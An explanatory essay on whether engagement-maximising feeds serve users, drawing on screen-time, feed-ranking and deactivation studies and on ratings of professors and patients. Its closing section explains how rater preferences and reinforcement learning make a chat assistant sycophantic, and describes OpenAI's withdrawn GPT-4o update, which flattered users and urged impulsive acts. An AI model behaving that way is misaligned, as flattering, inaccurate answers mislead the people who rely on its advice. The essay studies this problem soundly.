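Moreishness depends on the app's design as well as its content. Autoplay raises it because the next video starts before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. A menu of previews can raise it too. If each preview independently has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a menu of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. But a longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so it can help or harm the user.

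### Why session data cannot settle the matter

Now suppose the company makes its content better instead. Moreishness stays at 0, but q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the feed holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions again double from 5 items to 10, but utility also doubles, from 5 to 10. An engineer who saw only the average session length could not tell this improvement from the earlier change that reduced the user's utility to 0.

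The company can't infer users' utility even from the full distribution of session lengths. For example, when v = 3 and W = 1, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives the user a utility of 16, while a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 gives a utility of 1. Both feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of 14 items, because swapping p and q only swaps the lengths of the two phases. The company would need other evidence, such as survey answers or how often people choose to come back.

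The second premise can fail even for a user with no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a tap might find one excellent short video or a long series of mediocre ones. If the short format has v = 4 and q = 0.5, the long one has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and p = 0 for both, then the short format gives sessions of 2 items and a utility of 6, while the long one gives sessions of 5 items and a utility of 2.5. The longer session is worth less even though every choice to continue is sensible. Within the model, engagement and utility can rank content differently only if the more engaging content is more moreish, or if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

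Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

Some cases are mixed, because content that tempts people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p, with W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, session length and utility both rise from 5 to 6. At p = 0.8, sessions last 9 items but utility has fallen to 4.2, and at about p = 0.9, sessions last nearly 14 items and utility reaches zero. A company that began with rather dull content would be right to follow engagement for a while, but it could not tell from its session data when to stop.

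### Evidence of unwanted use

The model shows what would happen if people often carried on when they would rather stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how often this happens. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

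The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because a limit only removes options, and someone who always did what she wanted would have no reason to pay for one.

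People chosen by a second, independent lottery received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using these apps therefore seems to be partly a habit, meaning that use today increases demand tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model.

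Habit makes the total effect of weak self-control larger than the 22 minutes that limits removed directly. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to their results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the six apps for 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less. The economists' policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, gives the effect as about one-third of social media use, although that figure includes web browser use.

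The 31% is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. But they assumed that limits removed self-control problems completely, which makes the 31% estimate conservative, and the estimate rose when they reweighted the sample to better match the national population.

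The experiment lends some support to the model's assumption of foresight. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, though they did so repeatedly across surveys.

If self-control problems cause about a third of use, most use is wanted, and total engagement is meaningful evidence of value. But a ranking team tries to increase engagement, and the minutes it adds may be much less wanted than the rest. In the worked example, the user sees six items at p = 0.5 and wants five of them. The one she doesn't want is the item the company gained by raising p from 0.

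### Evidence from hurried choices

People can also misstate their preferences by choosing in a hurry. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues asked 981 people to pick four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and a gender. One group had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The other had 15 minutes and a slower clock, and was told this was plenty of time.

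The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group, though the difference was only marginally significant. Among the hurried participants, the gap was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices placed own-group recommendations about one position higher than other recommendations, and the one trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 positions higher.

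A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a weaker result. Participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group in either condition. The algorithms still moved own-group recommendations up by 1.9 positions after unhurried choices and 3.3 after hurried ones. Because an algorithm averages over many choices and then sorts by its predictions, a slight bias in the clicks can produce a sizeable gap in the ranking. But the experiment does not confirm that hurry makes people's own choices more biased. Agan (2025) has registered a larger version with 3,200 white men. Some of the hurried participants will have only one minute, because the researchers don't know how much time pressure is needed to produce an effect. The registry entry listed no results at its last update in July 2025.

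Agan and colleagues also compared two of Facebook's algorithms. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so the data behind the News Feed should contain more snap decisions than the data behind friend suggestions. The researchers then had 662 American users rate how much they wanted to see the posts by people among the first 60 items in their feeds. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 positions higher. A similar exercise with 436 of these users found no detectable gap in friend suggestions. Among 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India, posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 positions higher. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The lab experiment isolates the effect of hurry better, but its task is much less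 realistic.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that any system trained on behaviour will lean towards fast reactions, because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. What the system shows users then shapes what they do next, which becomes new training data. The paper is a position paper and adds no measurements of its own. The problem also occurs outside feeds. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of an algorithm that learns to predict the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, although the hospital would want the one she would reach on reflection.

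### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

A user who understands this could try to train the feed by refusing what tempts her and engaging only with what she values. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what that would require. It models each user as having a reflective self, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive self, which decides how long to stay. The algorithm observes whether users engage, infers each user's type, and recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

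In one of the paper's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to 10 tracks in a row when she accepts one of the singer's songs, but only 4 when she accepts calm music. If she accepts everything, the service has no reason to offer calm music. If she always accepts calm music, she has to accept the singer's songs less than 40% of the time for calm music to lead to more listening on average, because 40% of 10 is 4.

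Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Other listeners who do want to hear the singer make this even harder, since the service may classify her as one of them. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. A user who plans further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards her own interests; otherwise, she ends up behaving in the way that serves the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, and people with self-control problems are probably less likely than others to plan that far ahead.

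A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other use, considerably shortens the horizon over which a user must plan. It lets the user show a strong lack of interest without turning down as many songs. But Shirali's paper is purely theoretical, and its model assumes strategic users who press the button whenever doing so benefits them. Real users rarely give negative feedback, so the benefit in practice could be much smaller. The same analysis applies to a chat assistant that earns money from each exchange, where a student may gain from a long conversation while an engineer wants a quick answer.

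*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose behaviour was part habit and part planning. When the recommender only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into compulsive use. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left, and few found a balance. Adding a second component that discouraged long sessions reduced compulsive use, but over time many users left altogether, which few companies would accept. Balanced use became more stable when both components learned from every interaction. Because the researchers wrote the harm from long sessions into the simulation, the results show only that such a design could work for users who resemble the simulated ones.

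### Whether the reflective self deserves the last word

All of this assumes that the preferences people hold on reflection are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could also describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they simply adopt the long-run point of view. Agan and colleagues call considered choices "preferences" for convenience, but concede that there is no definitive way to know what someone truly prefers.

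A critic can ask why a person's planning self should overrule their impulsive self. Considered judgements can come from guilt or from a wish to be well read. A student who thinks she ought to revise every night may be better off if she sometimes gives in and sees her friends. The formula for utility also leaves out the impulsive self's pleasure, which a hedonist would count.

Adding a term to the model shows what difference this makes. Suppose each unwanted item gives the impulsive self a pleasure worth h, so the net loss per item is W − h. With h = 0.5, the user in the first table has a utility of 2.5 at p = 5/6 instead of 0. With h = 1, her utility stays at 5 however moreish the feed becomes. The claim that moreish content harms people therefore depends on the pleasure of idle scrolling being worth less than the time it takes.

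Setting a limit on scrolling is also a choice. Anyone who treats a user's scrolling at midnight as proof of what she wants has to give some weight to the limit she set at noon, and to the money she would pay for that limit. Her behaviour therefore doesn't point to a single set of preferences, but this doesn't establish which choice is the better guide to what she wants.

People's plans and impulses may be good guides to different things. Someone who decides in advance how long to spend on a feed can consider the whole evening, including the sleep she would lose. While scrolling, she acts on impulse, one video at a time, and no single video keeps her up much later. So there is good reason to trust her plan for total time, but much less reason to trust her advance judgment of which videos are fun.

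If people are right, on reflection, that less use would be better, cutting down should also make them feel better. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people in both treatment groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones, and their actual screen time came closer to their ideal. Those who received payments also reported better concentration and less distraction. But changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant, though a study of 2,000 people could easily miss small effects. The study's evidence that people want to use these apps less is stronger than its evidence that doing so makes them happier.

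Even if the reflective self is the better judge, a company that gives people less of what they click on, for their own good, can be accused of paternalism. The strength of that accusation depends on who makes the decision. In the experiment, users chose their own limits, and the benefits were larger for those who had said they wanted to cut down. This is hard to call paternalistic, although the surveys did nudge people towards setting limits. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in 2019 would have gone much further by banning infinite scroll and autoplay and setting a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media. Users could have changed the default limit, but the ban would have taken autoplay away even from someone who uses it to listen to lectures while cooking.

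Some designs help people who have lost control with little inconvenience to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss prompts that suggest taking a break. A user who is still interested can dismiss the prompt in a second, while one who is continuing on impulse gets a chance to leave, and the company doesn't need to know which user is which. A design that serves the reflective self can still include some tempting content. In the mixed case above, the user did best at p = 0.5, with one unwanted item in an average session, because more tempting content was also more valuable to her.

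The charge of paternalism is harder to answer when a company ranks posts by its own estimate of what users would want on reflection. Users can't easily check that estimate, and it may be based on other people's survey answers. Letting users say what they want from the feed and change it later would answer much of the objection, but it would do little for people who never open the settings.

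## What experiments on social feeds found about satisfaction and well-being

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking picks tweets that people want to see. They studied 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, as a reverse-chronological feed would have shown. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel.

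Users rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | 0.06 SD higher | 0.18 SD lower |
| Author expresses anger | 0.47 SD higher | 0.75 SD higher |
| Reader feels anger | 0.27 SD higher | 0.37 SD higher |

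The researchers scored participants' answers to the question in the first row as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". If the SD of these scores were 0.8, a gap of 0.06 SD would be about 0.05 points, equivalent to 5 in every 100 tweets moving from "indifferent" to "yes". The gap for political tweets would be about 0.14 points, equivalent to 14 in every 100 moving from "indifferent" to "no".

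The engagement feed left readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Tweets from the engagement feed also lowered readers' opinion of their political opponents by 0.17 SD and raised their opinion of their own side by 0.08 SD.

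Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each user, they kept the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in the engagement feed, but attacks on the other side were about as common.

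Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where rankings built on more considered choices favoured a user's own group less. On reflection, people may endorse political favouritism but not racial favouritism. But a feed based on stated preferences need not be so one-sided. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. Breaking ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side instead made hostile tweets much rarer, without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

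The simulation could only choose among about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so few of them may have been civil tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, with 53% aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey.

The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline too. Authors learn to write posts that the algorithm promotes, and users follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Both make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's long-run effect on what people see.

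### Posts that clash with users' values

Besides asking people about each post, researchers can find out whether a feed suits them by comparing it with their personal values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, which range from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers then scored posts on the same values, both in the feed of accounts each user followed and in the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selects.

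Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect users' values. But the paper, which 404 Media quotes, found an overall negative correlation between a user's values and the values in the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify. Three of the researchers write in an article reprinted by Stuff that X was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

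The researchers trace the mismatch to replies, which were rare but often went to posts that clashed with people's values, while likes mostly went to posts that fitted them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but they supply about 42% of the total weight if a reply counts ten times as much as a like, as on X in August 2026, and every other interaction counts the same as a like. With those weights, if a user likes thirteen posts about protecting forests and argues under one that mocks the idea, the one reply counts as much as ten of the likes.

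The content that X amplified was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The study's evidence suggests that Democrats object more than Republicans do to the posts they reply to, which would strengthen the feedback loop. But Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content, and that he would need more research to explain the gap. The study was observational, so it can't separate these causes.

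Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He said X had recently boosted its reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders would need X's data to check that claim.

A feed can also clash with people's values without leaving them dissatisfied. Someone who cares about tolerance may enjoy arguing with bigots, or think it a duty. Still, people seem to choose differently when they can rank posts by values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the order of posts in feeds that participants configured this way was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. Epstein himself warned that such feeds could become echo chambers.

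For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. They blamed this gap on the algorithm, which they said put engagement ahead of quality.

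The researchers then asked participants to put together a news feed for an invented person, which made them less tempted to give answers that made themselves look good. Participants rated these feeds as better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the invented person would find relevant and entertaining. But people tend to like what they have made themselves. The researchers also deliberately excluded four people who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so the interviews help explain how people think about the gap but can't show how common it is.

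### What happens when ranking is switched off

The most favourable evidence for engagement ranking is that people use social media less without it. Besides the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook test of a partly chronological feed in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. At Twitter, users in a group that the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

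Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). At the time, Australia was consulting on a law that would force platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off.

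Mosseri's explanation is that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 50 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post five times a day. The friends post 50 times a week and the brands 175 times, so brands fill 78% of the feed, even though the user may care much more about the friends. Some kind of ranking would help this user.

Constantin objects that the bill's supporters see time on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall. This is a fair reply to the engagement figure, but it doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction. She also argues that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may be true, but users who switched today would still get the brands' posts.

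Mosseri's claim is hard to evaluate without the data, and he has an obvious interest in the outcome. It also fits poorly with the near-tie that Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. Both could be right, since people may follow more brands on Instagram than on Twitter, and a survey about an app measures something different from ratings of single posts.

Users' own choices are also not conclusive evidence that the algorithmic feed satisfies them, because few people change any default. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research that found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

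Switching to chronological order can also make the content worse. In the 2020 experiments, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group viewed "marginally abusive" posts at about an 8% higher rate. The ranking's quality terms may have kept such posts down, and switching ranking off removes those terms too. That could explain why these results seem to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that the engagement feed was angrier.

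Two experiments made more selective changes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes one on X, in which a browser extension used a language model to flag political posts that supported violence or attacked opponents. The extension removed these posts from some participants' feeds and promoted them in others. Participants whose feeds had the posts removed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a team that judged the removal by engagement would have rejected it. But greater exposure to the posts was associated with more anger and sadness among both Democrats and Republicans.

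The other experiment took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own ranking algorithms. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed copied the engagement ranking of the major platforms. Diversifying what people saw reduced their exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). So a feed can move away from engagement ranking without the loss of satisfaction that Mosseri describes, at least on a small network whose users may be unusual.

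### From satisfaction with the feed to well-being

Satisfaction with a feed may have little to do with satisfaction with life. Facebook could compare the two in 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives. Cunningham and colleagues report the results from internal documents.

In a test against a holdout group, Facebook's new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. An increase of that size would, for instance, take the number from 200 to 201 in every 1,000 users. Changes in satisfaction with the news feed and in its measured relevance were barely significant or not significant. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being.

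This last result is more informative than most null results because the survey would probably have detected an average difference as small as 0.02 SD, if the two groups were of similar size. But it shows only that this change made little difference on average. Both groups had an engagement-based feed, so the survey could not show whether such feeds are better or worse for people than something else.

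Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

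Switching the feed algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither change had a significant effect on subjective well-being. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the study could reliably detect a well-being effect of switching the algorithm on only if it was around 0.16 SD or larger. For switching it off, the threshold was about 0.09 SD. Ranking changes usually have smaller effects on well-being than that, so the study could easily have missed one. Some participants also didn't stick to their assigned feed, which would make any effect look smaller.

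### What happens when people leave

In a more drastic test, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). These users spent less time online and more time with friends and family, and reported higher subjective well-being. They also knew less about the news, which an objective list theorist could count as a loss even if a hedonist might ignore it. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than the control group and put a lower value on it. This suggests that their earlier valuations partly reflected habit, or that they hadn't known what life without Facebook would be like.

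A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) had one group deactivate their accounts for six weeks and a control group deactivate for only the first week. The experiment involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025). On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the controls, and people who stayed off Instagram improved by 0.041.

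These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. *Reason* concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users, and noted that eight of the 27 co-authors were researchers at Meta, which owns both services. An exploratory analysis by Allcott and colleagues suggests that the effect for Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the effect for Instagram from women under 25.

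US school districts suing Meta and other companies allege in court filings that Meta had already found something similar in Project Mercury, a 2020 study it ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The filings say Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

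Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. However, a staff member privately insisted that the conclusions were valid, Carrier Management (2025) reports. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* reports that the project was also meant to examine political polarisation, news habits and daily social interactions.

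Meta's worry about the media narrative has some basis. People know when they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say they do. But the published experiments have the same weakness, and some of Meta's own researchers co-authored the largest one. The alleged findings also point in the same direction as the published ones. The allegations do not establish that the harm was larger than the published estimates, since that would depend on the size of the effect and the quality of the sample. They also come from one side in a lawsuit, and that side chose which documents to quote.

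### Services that users wish did not exist

In all of these experiments, people leave while their friends stay, so leaving has drawbacks unrelated to how good the service is. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

Suppose an app is worth −2 to a student when she and her friends all use it, perhaps because it takes up her evenings. If only her friends use it, she misses their plans and jokes, which is worth −5. If nobody uses it, the value is 0.

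| | Friends use the app | Nobody uses the app |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses it | −2 | Not applicable |
| Student doesn't use it | −5 | 0 |

Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps it. By this measure the app is worth 3 to the student, since leaving while others stay would take her from −2 to −5. Her daily use, her refusal to leave and her answer about payment all make her look satisfied, even though she would be better off by 2 if the app disappeared for everyone.

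Bursztyn and colleagues used experiments with real stakes to estimate how TikTok and Instagram affect students' welfare. The platforms made students better off on the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers accounted for harm to non-users, such as social exclusion. Large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

This problem differs from the one in the two-selves model because the student has no trouble controlling herself. She makes the best choice available to her and would make it again after careful thought. But her choices only show what she prefers given what her friends do, so the argument from revealed preference fails here even for someone who always acts on her considered preferences. Retention is a flawed measure of welfare for the same reason, since a service can keep its users by making life worse for those who leave.

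College students are likely to be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing, so the result may not hold for older users or for other services. The result also concerns whether the platforms exist, not how they rank posts. Instagram would still exclude people who weren't on it if it showed posts in chronological order. But the result does affect how to interpret the deactivation experiments, in which people who left Facebook felt slightly better even though their friends stayed. If being left out offset some of that improvement, they might have gained more had everyone left together.

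### Why small average effects settle little

An average can hide large effects on particular people. The gain of 0.060 SD from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone gained about that much. It could also mean that 20% of people gained 0.7 SD while the other 80% lost 0.1 SD:

(0.2 × 0.7) − (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06

In the second case, Facebook would be good for most of its users and quite bad for a large minority. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Staff at several platforms said they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, although others thought such differences were rare.

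Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread through other people. If a newspaper makes its headlines angrier because the algorithm ranks angry headlines higher, readers in the control group see them too, so comparing the control and treatment groups can't measure the effect on both. Many publishers report that they respond to changes in ranking, so this is a realistic concern.

Some effects may also outlast the algorithm that caused them. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on shifted a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no detectable effect. This is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have missed its political effect. Experiments could miss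 effects on well-being in the same way if, for example, a feed has already changed whom people compare themselves with.

None of this makes a small or null result evidence of harm. The deactivation experiments measured the effect of a whole service, including messages, groups and advertising, and ranking may account for only part of it. Both published experiments took place just before American elections, when feeds may be more unpleasant than usual. The differences by age and sex came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. Tiny benefits, such as seeing family photos, also add up across hundreds of millions of users, just as tiny harms do.

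Measures of specific experiences can be more informative than measures of general well-being, because they are closer to what a feed changes. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. One platform at the workshop reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise general well-being. A girl who stops getting messages from strange men is better off on almost any theory of welfare, even if her rating of her life stays the same.

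## When people approve of what does not benefit them

A company that distrusts clicks can ask people what they think instead. Their answers correct some errors. For example, a feed based on Twitter users' stated preferences was less angry. But people can only report benefits they have noticed, and they usually answer before the consequences arrive. Universities and hospitals had this problem long before people began rating chat assistants.

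### Ratings by students and patients

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West compared students' ratings of their professors with what the students went on to achieve. They studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Otherwise, able students might choose particular professors and make them look effective. All students in a course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, and many courses have a required follow-on course. Carrell and West could therefore track how a calculus professor's students did in calculus and then in later courses with other professors.

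Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings, but higher ratings were associated with worse results in later courses. Students of less experienced professors tended to do better in the introductory course and worse in the follow-on courses. This may be because some professors teach to the exam, while others demand a deeper understanding that helps students later. Students filling in a rating form know how the course felt and have some idea of their grade, but they can't know how they will do in next year's course.

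The effects were modest, with a professor one SD better than average raising students' grades by about 0.05 SD. Students at a military academy are also unusual, although Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan. The ratings were a reasonable guide to results in the introductory course, but a university that promoted professors on ratings alone would tend to favour those who prepared students less well for later courses.

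In the best-known study of patients, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues used a national American survey of nearly 52,000 adults to compare the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for differences in health and background. The most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, 8.8% higher health spending and a 26% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Doctors might be pleasing patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that don't help.

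But illness could also explain the result. People who are close to death see more of their doctors, who may spend more time with them, and a survey can't fully adjust for how ill someone is. In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) examined data from the same survey and found the association only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented. If pleasing but poor care were killing patients, one would expect the association to appear among preventable deaths. Of five questions about care, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly associated with mortality.

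Most other research has found the opposite. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*, and found that better reported experiences generally went with safer and more effective care. These studies are mostly observational too, and a well-run hospital may provide both better experiences and better care without either causing the other. The evidence on patients therefore doesn't show that satisfaction is bad for health. The evidence on students is stronger because they were randomly assigned to teachers.

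### How ratings train a chat assistant

A chat assistant begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first trains such a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well.

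The score often comes from a preference model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can ignore a letter from her landlord. The accurate answer is that she may lose her rights if she doesn't reply, while a more reassuring answer is that she is clearly in the right and has nothing to worry about. If raters who don't know the law prefer the reassuring answer 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

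This small gap can have a large effect on what the assistant does. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the usual penalty, the assistant's best strategy multiplies the old odds of giving answer A over answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a larger β means a heavier penalty. If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the odds become about 55 to 1, so the assistant gives the reassuring answer 98% of the time, although 45% of raters preferred the accurate one.

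Nobody in this example wanted a dishonest assistant, and the raters only slightly preferred comforting answers. The result is still sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A developer can counter it by using expert raters or scoring accuracy separately, but accuracy is much harder to score for advice about a marriage than for a sum or a piece of code.

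### An update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, OpenAI later wrote, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

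This can happen even if nobody alters the main signal. Suppose the main signal is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the score from the thumbs buttons is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

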